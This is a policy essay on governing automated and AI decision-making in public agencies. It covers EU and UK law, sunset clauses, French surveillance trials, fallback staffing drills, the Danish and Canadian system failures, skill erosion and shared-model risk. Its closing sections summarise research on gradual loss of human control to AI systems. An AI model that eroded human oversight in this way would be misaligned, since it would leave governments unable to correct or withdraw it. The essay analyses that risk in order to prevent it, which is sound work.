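Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Having an official sign each decision does not always take a system outside Article 22. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits system at the recommendation stage if officials nearly always follow its recommendations. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, so a drafter should check whether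 that change has become law.

Britain's 2025 Act replaced the general restriction with a general permission, subject to safeguards, and these provisions took effect in February 2026. The safeguards apply when a decision is made without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can define "meaningful" by regulation if both Houses of Parliament approve. A permissive definition could therefore remove the safeguards from a large number of decisions without any change to the software. The Act does not give public bodies any new power to make decisions. They still need a statute such as the Social Security Act for that.

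Australia's permissions for automated decisions are scattered across many statutes. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which examined unlawful automated debt claims against people on benefits, recommended a consistent legal framework, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on one in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, a narrower reform of the Privacy Act will require government agencies to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially assist. This will help people find out about automation but will not give anyone a new power to stop it.

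### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act covers many of the same systems through product safety rules. It classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to help examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

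A public body that uses a high-risk system will have to assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use and register it in an EU database. It will also have to assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and inform the people affected. If the body has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the regulator. Few other laws require suspension. The weakness is that the body operating the system also judges whether the danger exists.

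The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. Most of Finland's automated decisions therefore probably fall outside it, and a German agency that programs a benefit formula by hand would have no duty under the Act to suspend the formula. A national law can close that gap by applying its suspension rule to all automated decisions, whatever the technology.

### Lessons from delegating to agencies

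Legislatures have long given power to agencies that know more than legislators do and may pursue different aims, the combination that Aghion and Tirole modelled. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law for lessons about delegating to AI. It is mainly about using AI to govern AI, so its conclusions apply to decisions about benefits and permits only by analogy.

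Under American law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its use of delegated power, and must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. By that standard, a law allowing AI "to improve the delivery of benefits" would be far too loose. A list of the decisions the system may make would be much better, and a legislature that wanted AI to refuse asylum claims would have to say so explicitly.

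Courts can also check an agency's reasons without knowing whether its decision was technically correct. They ask whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, not justifications it invented afterwards. Fixed-rule software can already meet this test, but a language model is harder to hold to it because its explanations are unreliable. Caputo suggests that courts might eventually learn more about a model, by inspecting its internal workings or monitoring its written reasoning, than they can about an official.

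Caputo also argues that public participation makes decisions better as well as more legitimate, because the people affected know things the agency does not. If the agency in the earlier example had published its draft rules for comment, houseboat residents could have told it about mooring fees before the system misread any. He also regards delegation as valuable rather than as a necessary evil. If Congress did all the work of its agencies, it could no longer function as a legislature, and AI may prove better than officials at some tasks.

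Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and the Supreme Court is revising the doctrine he relies on. Software also differs from an agency in how it can be held to account. Schmitz and Bryson argue that bureaucracies can hold officials to account because officials respond to penalties. Penalties do not deter software, so drafters have to assign any duty to give reasons or keep records to a person who would respond to them.

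### Laws that end on a date

A sunset clause makes a power expire on a set date unless a majority votes to renew it, so ending the power no longer requires a vote. Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) argues that temporary laws give a legislature time to learn and should be preferred when responding to newly recognised risks. Rebecca Kysar, who studied expiring tax provisions in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), was more sceptical, arguing that each expiry gives interest groups a new occasion to lobby. A software supplier whose contract depends on renewal will probably lobby harder than the people its system wrongly refused, who may not know that others were wrongly refused too.

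Whether a sunset clause helps depends on how well the legislature distinguishes good powers from bad ones. Suppose parliament creates 100 powers, of which 30 turn out badly. If the powers are permanent and parliament repeals a fifth of the bad ones, 24 bad powers remain. If all 100 expire and parliament renews 90% of them without looking closely, about 27 bad powers remain and 7 good ones are lost, which is worse on both counts. If it still renews 90% of the good powers but only 30% of the bad, 9 bad ones remain. A high renewal rate alone therefore doesn't prove that sunset clauses fail. Stronger evidence would be cases in which a legislature renewed a power despite poor results.

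### France's temporary surveillance

In one such case, a French law of May 2023 allowed a trial of algorithmic video surveillance ahead of the Paris Olympics. The software looks for predefined types of event, such as an abandoned object or a sudden crowd movement, and alerts an operator, who decides what to do. The law bans facial recognition, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026). The alerts are not administrative decisions, but the trial had an end date from the start, which parliament has since moved twice.

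The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension that April because it had no link with the original bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a submission on another law. The trial lapsed. An Olympics law of 20 March 2026 revived it until 31 December 2027, according to an amendment on the website of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house.

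The evidence from the trial was weak. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 02 février 2026* (2026), a deputy quoted the official evaluation's findings that performance varied from task to task and that results for crowd movements were "still uncertain". The evaluation, available from Vie publique, also describes a very tight timetable and less interest in the software during the Games than one might expect. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, nevertheless called the software indispensable and said that it merely helped operators who had too many screens to watch.

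In May 2026 the Senate voted to extend the trial again, to the end of 2030, according to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*. A committee of the lower house then adopted *Amendement n°CL318* (Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, 2026), which cited the evaluation and deleted the extension. The government restored the extension with its own amendment in the Assemblée nationale. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues tried to keep the 2027 date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software worked, but the law of 18 August 2026 extended the trial to 31 December 2030.

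The same law lets the trial cover buildings and public places at particular risk. Previously, it covered sports, cultural and recreational events and the transport serving them. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) points out that an authorisation can last three months and be renewed for as long as the threat persists, which in practice could mean almost permanently. The group also asks whether the evaluation committee will continue its work.

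The sunset clause still had some effect. It led to an evaluation, gave opponents several occasions to object, and left the trial without legal authority for nearly a year. That gap mattered because French law otherwise gives little room for such software. In January 2026 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ruled in a dispute with the city of Nice that no law authorised the systematic algorithmic analysis of camera images. One attempt at expansion also failed. The lower house had adopted a text for a similar trial in shops, but a joint committee of both houses kept it out of the August law.

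The timing of the second extension is harder to defend. It became law five months after the first, when the first still had sixteen months to run, so there was little new evidence to consider. The government can reply that the 2030 Winter Games in the Alps need preparation, and a speaker in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale complained that there had been too little time before the Paris Games. But the need for preparation is a reason to resolve the doubts early, and does not explain why parliament widened the trial before they were resolved.

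French number-plate readers followed a similar course with fewer votes. The police began a two-year trial in 2007, and a ministerial order made it permanent in 2009, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST, quand Nuñez attaque* (2026). Police could keep readings for fifteen days if they matched no wanted or stolen vehicle, and the 2026 law extends retention to a year. The Conseil d'État, in its advice on the bill, *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la sécurité du quotidien* (2026), drew attention to a general pattern of security measures that are first justified as exceptional and later become permanent or spread in stages.

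Two policing examples from one country cannot show how often legislatures renew temporary powers, especially since both attracted attention because they lasted. But the pressure to renew would probably be stronger for benefits. France could let its trial lapse and still have working cameras. If the power to decide a million claims a year expired and too few officials remained to take over, some 83,000 claims would go undecided every month, and hardly any parliament would vote for that.

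### Making renewal a real decision

Parliament has a real choice only if it can refuse renewal without causing a disaster. Expiry should therefore move the system back to an earlier stage. When the system's power to decide ends, it could keep making recommendations for another year while officials make the decisions. Claims would take longer, but people would still get answers. The agency would need to have kept enough officials to do this work.

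Legislators need evidence from someone who does not run the system before they vote on renewing the power. If the power lasts three years and an audit office reports six months before it ends, the report can cover about two and a half years of decisions. The original law should state what the report must measure, including the error limits, because by renewal time the agency will favour some of its own figures over others. The law can also make the power lapse if the report does not appear, which gives the agency a reason to hand over its data.

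Renewal also needs its own bill. The French rule against unrelated amendments blocked one attempt to add the extension to a transport law, but the government could still use a large security bill to run the trial for longer and in more locations. A deputy who would have accepted more time for testing but not more locations had to oppose both in the same article. Separate votes would have shown how much support each change had.

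### Different hands for widening and stopping

Legal authority that is easy to withdraw tends to be easy to extend. If a minister can end a handover by signing an order, her successor could extend it to disability benefit the same way. Requiring a statute for both makes extension harder, but a faulty system may then keep refusing claims for months while parliament debates whether to withdraw it.

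The danger grows with automation because one change can take effect everywhere at once. A government that wanted officials to refuse more asylum claims would have to persuade or replace many of them, and some would object or warn the public. If the system were fully automated, changing one threshold might be enough. Schmitz and Bryson argue that differences of conscience among officials help keep a state stable, and that AI could weaken a bureaucracy's ability to resist "bouts of policy extremism".

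The solution is to separate the power to extend the system from the power to suspend it. Parliament alone could add new kinds of decision, while the head of the agency or an outside body could suspend the system immediately. Suspension should be easier because stopping too early does less harm than stopping too late, and because the people who commissioned a system are often the last to admit that it has failed. France's trial leaves more of these powers with the government. The interior minister draws up the list of buildings by order, and the prefect, the state's local representative, authorises the surveillance and suspends it. The amended text requires suspension as soon as the conditions for an authorisation are no longer met, but it relies on the prefect to notice when that happens.

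There are good arguments against separation. A government that wanted to spend less on disability benefit could suspend the system that awards it and let claims pile up, so the law has to keep existing payments going and require officials to decide new claims within a deadline. Giving several bodies the power to suspend will also cause more false alarms. If each of three bodies has an independent 5% chance a year of stopping a sound system, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. Each body may also wait for another to act, so the law should require one of them to act when errors pass the limit.

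The law can separate the power to extend an AI system's authority from the power to withdraw it, but in most countries a government with a majority could later repeal that separation. Repeal would require a public vote, whereas a minister who holds both powers could extend the system's authority by changing a list. An agency can also extend that authority without changing the list or the legal wording, by reviewing 1% of decisions instead of 10%, or by lowering the score at which it refuses people. The law should treat such changes as extensions too.

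### A sample clause

A housing benefit law could combine these elements roughly as follows. The periods and percentages are illustrations.

1. The head of the housing benefit agency is the decision-maker for every decision that the system produces and answers for it on appeal.
2. The agency may use the system to calculate and award housing benefit, and to refuse a claim when the applicant's savings exceed the legal limit. It may not use the system to suspend payments or to judge hardship.
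3. An official decides the claim if the applicant reports a relevant fact that the system does not consider.
4. Every refusal states the rule and facts that produced it, and tells the applicant how to have an official decide again.
5. Only parliament may add to the decisions in paragraph 2. The agency may not reduce human review, or make a change that alters more than 1% of results on stored test claims, until the audit office has published its approval.
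6. The head of the agency must suspend the system when serious errors exceed the published limit. The audit office may suspend it at any time and must publish its reasons.
7. During a suspension, existing payments continue and officials decide new claims within the usual deadline. The system may restart only after the audit office confirms that it has passed the original tests again.
8. The power to decide ends after three years. The audit office publishes an evaluation at least six months earlier, and parliament may renew the power only by an act that deals with nothing else.
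9. If parliament does not renew the power, the system may make recommendations for one more year, after which the agency stops using it.

Paragraph 5 may be the hardest to enforce, because software changes often and a supplier may not tell the agency about every update. A change that affected only a small group would also fall below the 1% limit. If houseboat residents make 1% of claims, a change that reversed the result for half of them would alter only 0.5% of results. The audit office could set a limit for each group that the agency tests separately.

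Paragraph 7 depends more on money and staff than on wording. An agency that handles a million claims a year would need officials to decide about 19,000 claims in the first week of a suspension.

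## Keeping the ability to decide without the system

If the agency suspended the system, officials would have to take over its claims at short notice. At 45 minutes a claim, an official decides about 50 claims in a working week, so the agency would need roughly 385 officials to keep up. If it had only 60 left, about 16,000 claims would go undecided in the first week, and the head of the agency would face strong pressure to switch the faulty system back on. The legal power to suspend the system is therefore of little use unless the agency keeps enough officials to decide claims without it.

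### What fallback capacity consists of

Officials are the most expensive part of the fallback, but the agency can reduce the number it needs. Suppose that 70% of its decisions renew an existing award. If the law lets it go on paying those tenants at the old rate until somebody reaches their file, only about 5,800 claims a week need an official straight away, and 115 people can decide them. In normal times those people can handle appeals, complaints or another benefit. (They cannot also be the reserve for a second agency with the same system, since both agencies might need them in the same week.)

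The reserve officials need practice on real claims, because training exercises tend to leave out complications such as a missing payslip or a tenant who has just moved in with his sister. If each of the 115 officials decides ten randomly drawn claims a month without seeing the system's result, the work takes each of them one working day a month, which adds up to a little over five full-time posts. It also gives the agency 1,150 blind checks a month, more than twice the monthly sample of 500 that it needs anyway once the system is deciding claims.

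The records have to make sense to someone who has only the file. An official needs the application, the evidence, the current award and the date of the next payment. They cannot decide a claim from a risk score and a generated summary alone. If staff can find a file only through the system's search screen, the agency also needs a separate copy of the index.

A manual procedure can go out of date without anyone noticing. When parliament changes the rent limit, developers update the software at once, but people may forget to update the guidance for officials, who no longer decide claims. The procedure also has to cover payment. If the system produces the payment file for the bank, an official can approve a claim by hand and the tenant will still receive nothing.

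The contract with the supplier also has to guarantee that the agency can access its records and settings, and that service continues while the agency moves the work elsewhere.

### Testing it with a timed drill

The agency can find out whether the fallback works by switching the system off for a small team. It might take 20 officials from the reserve, end their access to the system on a Monday morning, and give them 1,000 new claims, the number they should be able to decide in a week. They work from the records and the written procedure, and carry each decision through to a payment that a supervisor releases. The week starts when their access ends, so it includes time spent looking for passwords and forms.

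Suppose the officials decide 600 claims, or 30 each instead of 50, partly because 80 files will not open without the system. The agency would then need about 640 officials for its full caseload, or about 190 if it can postpone the renewals. Even then, its reserve of 115 would be too small, and repairing the files may be cheaper than hiring another 75 officials.

| Part of the fallback | What the drill measures | Warning sign |
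|---|---|---|
| Officials | Claims decided per person per week | Fewer than the staffing plan assumes |
| Practice | Serious errors that blind reviewers find | More than officials made before the handover |
| Records | Share of files that officials can read without the system | Claims that wait for a document nobody can open |
| Procedures | Time from the cut-off to the first payment | Guidance older than the current law |
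| Contract rights | Time another team needs to load an export and reproduce past awards | An export that only the supplier can read |

The drill should not make claimants wait longer. If the system is working normally, it can decide the remaining 400 claims at the end of the week. The agency should keep the date secret from the team, since officials who know it can print the guidance the day before. One drill a year is a reasonable minimum, with another after any large change in the law.

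Two national governments learned what their fallback was worth during a real failure.

### Denmark's debt collection

Denmark merged the collection of debts to public bodies, such as unpaid taxes, fines and child support, under its tax administration, SKAT, which was to use a single computer system called EFI for the work. According to Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office, the bill for the merger described EFI as a precondition for more efficient collection and scheduled it to start in the first half of 2007. In June 2010 SKAT was still not using EFI, but it had meanwhile made savings on collection staff. In comments published with Rigsrevisionen's *SKATs fusion af inddrivelsesområdet*, parliament's public accounts committee criticised SKAT for the missing system and for not making sure it had people with the right skills.

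Part of EFI, SKAT's debt collection system, started in September 2013. Rigsrevisionen's *SKATs forvaltning af restancer* (2014) reports that SKAT reduced its collection work from April and stopped it altogether in August, while it transferred 19.1 million claims against 600,000 debtors. SKAT knew that some of the old data were wrong, including the dates on which debts would expire, but transferred the errors too. It had no plan for how many people would do the work the unfinished system could not do, or for how long they would have to do it by hand.

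A year later SKAT assigned 80% of its collection resources to repairs until December 2014. The collection division had about 1,200 full-time posts, so this left the equivalent of about 240 people to collect debts. Total arrears had already risen from 64.5 billion to 68.5 billion kroner in the first half of 2014, although interest accounts for some of the increase. Debts could also expire during the delay, because most lapse after three years unless SKAT acts to recover them.

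Rigsrevisionen (2016) reports that the tax ministry decided to close EFI in September 2015. A temporary organisation took over, working largely by hand, while the ministry began to build a replacement. As late as 2018, the authorities' only action on most of the debt was to deduct it from tax refunds.

### Canada's payroll

In 2016 the Canadian government replaced its 40-year-old payroll system, which paid 290,000 employees, with a new one called Phoenix. The government expected to save $70 million a year, mainly by employing fewer pay advisors, the specialists who process pay and correct errors. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the government planned to replace about 1,200 advisor positions in 46 departments with 550 positions, including 460 advisors, at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick.

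The plan depended on how many employees' files one advisor could handle. Advisors averaged 184 files each before the change, and the government expected this to rise to 200 after centralisation and 400 with Phoenix. By July 2015 it knew that advisors in Miramichi were handling about 150 each, largely because many experienced advisors had not moved there and the new ones lacked training. At that rate the centre needed about 1,230 advisors, not 460, for the 184,000 files it was due to receive. The executives in charge neither hired more people nor changed the schedule.

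The executives also cancelled the only pilot, because the system had major defects and there was no time for another pilot without delaying the launch. Gartner, a consultancy, recommended starting with a few departments and running the old and new systems side by side, but the executives did not consider this advice before the launch. In January 2016 the department warned other departments of the risks of delaying the launch, including that it lacked the money and pay advisors to keep the old system running. The government had therefore lost much of its ability to fall back on the old system before Phoenix paid anyone.

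The department finished a contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch and did not test it. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problem. About 30% of employees had a pay error in early April 2016, six weeks after the first departments switched, and 51% did a year later. By June 2017, the system's errors had left more than $520 million in overpayments and underpayments outstanding.

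The auditor general later warned that repairs would cost more than the projected $540 million, according to the Ottawa Business Journal's *Cost to fix Phoenix pay system to surpass $540 million*. The projected cost alone equals nearly eight years of the expected savings. The government is now preparing to replace Phoenix with Dayforce. Canadian HR Reporter's *From Phoenix to Dayforce* cites a newer audit that found slow progress in simplifying the pay rules, so the government is customising the new software to fit them. Simpler rules would also have made it easier for people to calculate pay by hand.

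### What carries over to AI

Neither EFI nor Phoenix was an AI system. Phoenix was commercial payroll software with missing functions, and many of EFI's problems came from bad data and unfinished links to other systems. A language model that misreads a tenant's letter fails differently. Pay errors are also easier to notice than most wrong refusals, because employees know roughly what they should receive.

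Both governments counted on staff savings before establishing that their new systems could do the work, and both then needed experienced people to repair the damage. The same can happen with any software that replaces officials, and an AI system may make it more likely if a successful demonstration persuades managers to cut posts early. Two well-known failures are not evidence of how often such projects go wrong, but they do show that a contingency plan is incomplete if it depends on the system continuing to run.

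### How skills fade

Keeping officials in their posts does not guarantee that they can still do the work. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studied an accounting firm whose staff had come to depend on automated software. It found that growing reliance made both the staff and the organisation complacent, and that staff became less aware of what the work involved, did less to maintain their competence, and checked the results less carefully.

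Officials in a benefits office could lose the ability to decide without the software in three ways: they may no longer know which facts determine an award, they may not have calculated one for years, and they may no longer notice when a result looks wrong. Each problem makes the others worse, because an official who cannot judge a result has more reason to trust the software and even less occasion to practise.

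The firm's experience also suggests that an agency should not rely on asking people whether they could manage without the system, because Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that neither workers nor managers may acknowledge that skills have been lost. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), an earlier paper by the same group, examined an IT service firm whose managers stopped using software that kept its accounts of fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. The software had seemed to work well, and the loss of skill became apparent when it was gone. Case studies like these can show how skills fade, but not how often or how fast.

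Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. The AI helps doctors find adenomas, growths in the colon that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The data ran from September 2021 to March 2022, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. Zhou (2025) reviews the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

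HMP Global Learning Network reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the real effect could be small or very large. Detection also depends heavily on patients' age and sex. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds were still 31% lower once doctors had been exposed to AI.

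The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, gave several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also different from applying a benefit rule, which an official can look up. For a public agency, the speed of the decline is the most important finding. If experienced doctors can lose some of their skill within a few months, a yearly drill may reveal the same loss in officials too late, which is a reason to have them decide a few claims every month.

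### What it is worth to keep the choice open

Fallback capacity costs money every year, and in most years the agency will not use it. Suppose that it costs £2 million. There is a 20% chance that the agency will have to withdraw the system, and a withdrawal would cost £40 million without fallback and £5 million with it. Both figures include the losses of claimants who wait for their money. The expected saving from fallback is

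0.20 × (£40 million − £5 million) = £7 million,

which is £5 million more than it costs. If p is the chance of withdrawal, fallback pays for itself when

p × £35 million > £2 million,

or when p is above about 5.7%. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely for a new system, but the agency only has to judge whether it is above or below 5.7%.

The calculation assumes that the fallback works. If the officials are out of practice and half the files are unreadable, a withdrawal might cost £25 million instead of £5 million. The expected saving then drops from £7 million to £3 million, and keeping the fallback saves money on average only if the chance of withdrawal is above about 13%. A drill that uncovers the weakness in time is therefore worth up to £4 million, less the cost of the repairs.

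Keeping the ability to decide without the system is a form of insurance, but it also has option value because the agency will learn more about the system as it uses it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained option value in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. The owner can develop the area later, but cannot restore it once it is developed. If she will know more in a few years, she should count the chance to act on that knowledge as a benefit of waiting. In the same year, Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* similarly showed that a decision-maker who replaces uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

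Dismissing a team of experienced officials is hard to reverse, because training another can take years. Suppose the £2 million pays for one year of fallback, and any serious flaw would appear during that year. The agency can keep the officials for the year and then decide whether to dismiss them, which costs £2 million for an expected saving of £7 million. Keeping them for ten years would cost £20 million for the same expected saving, so if that were the only alternative, dismissing them now would look better. But dismissing them now gives up the option of keeping them for one year and then deciding.

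In practice some flaws appear later, after a change in the law or the software, so the agency should shrink the reserve gradually. After several good years, the chance of a withdrawal might fall to 3% a year. The full fallback would then prevent an expected £1.05 million in damage a year, less than its £2 million cost. A smaller team that cost £500,000 and cut the damage from a withdrawal from £40 million to £20 million would prevent an expected £600,000 a year, so it would still be worth keeping.

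### Idle staff and people kept waiting

A finance minister could object that the reserve wastes money by paying people to be able to do work that software already does. £2 million a year would pay for 50 officials at £40,000 each, who could decide 2,500 claims a week in a service with a backlog. They would help people who are already waiting, while the reserve guards against a system failure that may never happen.

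This is a good argument against a reserve of officials who neither practise nor do other work, because they cost the full amount and lose their skills anyway. It is weaker against officials who spend one day a month on blind checks and most of their time on appeals or another benefit. Most of their pay covers work that somebody would have to do in any case, and the extra cost is the monthly practice, the drills and the upkeep of the records.

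The other half of the objection is that claimants suffer if the agency delays a better system until it has built a perfect fallback. For an existing benefit, the agency has little to build, because the officials who have been deciding claims are still there when the system starts and still know how to do it. The agency can launch without delay and postpone only the dismissals. A new benefit is harder because no official has decided claims for it, so the agency may have to train a small team before launch.

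Some services need little fallback. If a council has to switch off the system that renews parking permits, it can extend every current permit by six months without hiring extra staff. The case for a reserve is strongest where people would lose income or a home while they waited, and where the agency has no simple provisional decision to give them.

### When applications multiply

Even if an agency keeps all its officials, a growing caseload can leave it unable to decide without the system. AI adds to the caseload by making claims, complaints and appeals easier to write, though this also helps people who are entitled to a benefit but were put off by the form.

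Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for surges of this kind in 12 countries. They started with 2,288 services and kept 84 cases, from 11 countries, in which an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. Officials did so in 58 cases. The number of requests rose in 50 cases, requests became longer or more complex in 76, and both happened in 42. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, attributed most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

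This evidence does not show that caseloads have grown beyond human capacity. Schmitz and colleagues call the effects so far moderate and consider an acute collapse unlikely. Their method cannot establish that AI caused any of the surges. Only 25 of the cases have figures over time, and some increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. They expect the risk to be highest where a successful claim is worth a lot of money and where the difficulty of applying once kept the number of claims down, which is true of many benefits.

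Even a moderate increase in the number and length of claims can make a fallback plan obsolete. Suppose claims rise by 20% and each takes 25% longer to read. The agency's work grows by half (1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5), and it needs about 580 officials instead of 385 to decide every claim by hand. The agency may not notice this while the system is running, because software reads a long letter almost as quickly as a short one. It should recalculate its reserve every year from the current number and length of claims.

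Governments introduced AI tools in response to the surge in 21 of the 84 cases. That may be sensible, but an agency can end up receiving more claims than its officials could ever read, which makes the handover harder to reverse. Schmitz and colleagues describe other responses, each with drawbacks. Fees and compulsory appointments work quickly but deter poor and vulnerable people most, and many countries forbid fees for welfare applications. A secure digital identity lets an agency limit how many claims one person can submit, but doesn't make the claims shorter. Structured forms are quicker for people to read, but they can leave out facts that matter, as the housing form with its six codes did. An agency could ask for a one-page summary with every long application, so that its officials could read the summaries first if they had to take over.

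### When the supplier withdraws the model

The chance of withdrawal in the calculation above has to include withdrawals the agency did not choose. Agencies faced this problem before AI. Canada built Phoenix on software whose owner expected to stop supporting that version in 2018, two years after Phoenix launched. The department had made no plan to upgrade, and secured a one-year extension of its maintenance contract.

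AI suppliers can retire a model much sooner after its release, as happened with GPT-4.5 during the experiment on trust in AI assistants. Even if a model is still available, an agency may be unable to reproduce an old result. Schmitz and colleagues built their 2026 dataset with two Gemini models, one of them a preview version, and warn that a second run might not produce the same data. An agency may have to explain to a tribunal why it refused a claim using a model that no longer exists, so it needs to have kept the inputs, the output and the rule that an official would have applied.

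The notice period in the contract should be at least as long as the agency needs to replace the model. If testing the new version takes six weeks, repairs take four, and a second test takes another six, the agency needs 16 weeks. With 90 days' notice, the agency would be about three weeks short, and its officials would have to decide claims without the model during that time.

A notice period does not help if the supplier suspends the model overnight, for example after a security incident. A second model from another supplier could take over at once if the agency has already tested it on the same claims and the two models do not depend on the same data centre. The agency could also use an open-weight model, which it can copy and run on its own computers. The supplier cannot switch off that copy, but the agency has to employ people who can maintain it. Both arrangements protect against the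 loss of a supplier, but if the agency has to stop because a court has ruled against automated refusals, only officials can decide the claims.

The agency should negotiate its exit terms before it signs, while other suppliers are still competing for the work. They should cover at least:

- notice of any retirement or change of model, and continued access to the old version until the new one has passed its tests;
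- a complete export of records, settings and logs once a year, at no extra charge, for use in the drill;
- a fixed price for help with moving to another supplier or back to officials;
- the right to end the contract without a penalty if the agency, a court or the audit office suspends the system.

Compensation is a poor substitute for these terms. The Danish tax ministry sued KMD, the company that supplied EFI, for 692 million kroner and settled for 200 million, according to DKNyt. Half of that came in cash and the rest as discounts on other KMD contracts.

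## Checking what many small handovers add up to

An agency with practised officials, readable files and good exit terms can show that it could go back to deciding by hand. Twenty agencies may each be able to show this, yet the government might be unable to bring them all back to deciding by hand in the same month. Similarly, a bank can pay out any one customer's savings but not every customer's on the same morning.

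*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a more drastic version of this problem, gradual loss of control, in which less severe disruptions accumulate and weaken a system's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. In public administration, this accumulation would be hard to spot because most individual handovers would make a service faster or cheaper.

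### How reversible steps could add up

The argument that reversible steps can add up to an irreversible change has three premises.

1. Agencies judge each handover on its own. Canada's questionnaire, for example, scores one system at a time.
2. Their fallbacks draw on the same people and suppliers. Several agencies may plan to borrow the same experienced officials, and may have bought the same language model under different brand names.
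3. Nobody has the job of watching the total. The head of each agency answers for one fallback plan, and an auditor who checks the plans separately may find nothing wrong with any of them.

If all three premises are true, a government can lose the ability to go back even though every agency, considered alone, has kept it. But this shows only that the government could not go back quickly. It could still train new officials if it had a few years and wanted to. The conclusion that the change is permanent needs a fourth premise, that by the time anyone notices the problem, the government will be unable or unwilling to rebuild what it has lost.

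### Twenty agencies and one reserve

Suppose that 20 agencies each need 100 officials to keep urgent decisions going if their system fails. They all count on a common reserve of 200, which is enough for two agencies at a time. Each system has a 5% chance of failing in a given quarter, and the failures are independent. The chance that three or more agencies fail in the same quarter is

1 − (0.95^20 + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19 + 190 × 0.05² × 0.95^18) ≈ 7.5%.

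The three terms in brackets are the chances that no agency fails, that exactly one fails and that exactly two fail. The reserve would be too small about once every three years.

No single agency causes the risk of a shortage. The chance of one is about 0.1% when five agencies share the reserve and 1.2% when ten do. The twentieth agency to join adds less than one percentage point, so an official who considers only that step has little reason to object.

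The risk is higher for an agency whose own system has just failed. There is a 25% chance that at least two of the other 19 systems have failed in the same quarter. In that case the reserve cannot cover them all, and the agency's fallback plan, which provides for 100 officials, falls short.

Now suppose all 20 agencies use the same model, and the supplier has a 5% chance of withdrawing it in a given quarter. If it does, all 20 fail at once and together need 2,000 officials.

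| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agencies failing per quarter | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the reserve is too small | 7.5% | 5% |
| Shortage when it is too small | Usually 100 officials | 1,800 officials |
| Average shortage over all quarters | 9 officials | 90 officials |

A finance ministry that looked only at how often the reserve would run out would conclude that the shared model was safer. But the shared model's average shortage is nearly ten times as large, and it all comes in one quarter.

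Sharing a reserve is sensible when failures are independent. If every agency kept its own 100 officials, the government would need 2,000, whereas a common reserve of 400 would be enough in 99.7% of quarters. At £40,000 an official, that saves £64 million a year. Sharing a reserve becomes dangerous when the agencies also share a model. Dividing them equally between two models helps less than one might expect. The chance of losing at least one model in a quarter is almost 10%, and the ten agencies affected would need 1,000 officials from a reserve of 400. But the other ten would still be working, and their model could take over the remaining decisions if the government had already tested it on those decisions.

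Canada's payroll failure had a similar structure, because dozens of departments had come to depend on one centre and one system.

Agencies also depend on shared resources that rarely appear in a staffing plan. Officials who decide housing benefit by hand still need to know the tenant's income, which they may get from the tax office. If the tax office's system has failed too, they cannot decide the claim. Shared capacity for redress can also run short. Suppose a tribunal can hear 2,000 appeals a month, and each agency assumes it could send 500 more after a serious fault. If four agencies had faults in the same month, their extra appeals would leave the tribunal no time for its ordinary cases.

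### From a shortage of officials to a loss of control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, supports the fourth premise by arguing that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden leap in what AI can do. States have served their citizens partly because they needed their cooperation. A government depends on workers to pay taxes, on soldiers and police to enforce its orders, and on officials to run its offices, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems do most of the work, the government needs that cooperation less, and elections have to do more to keep it responsive.

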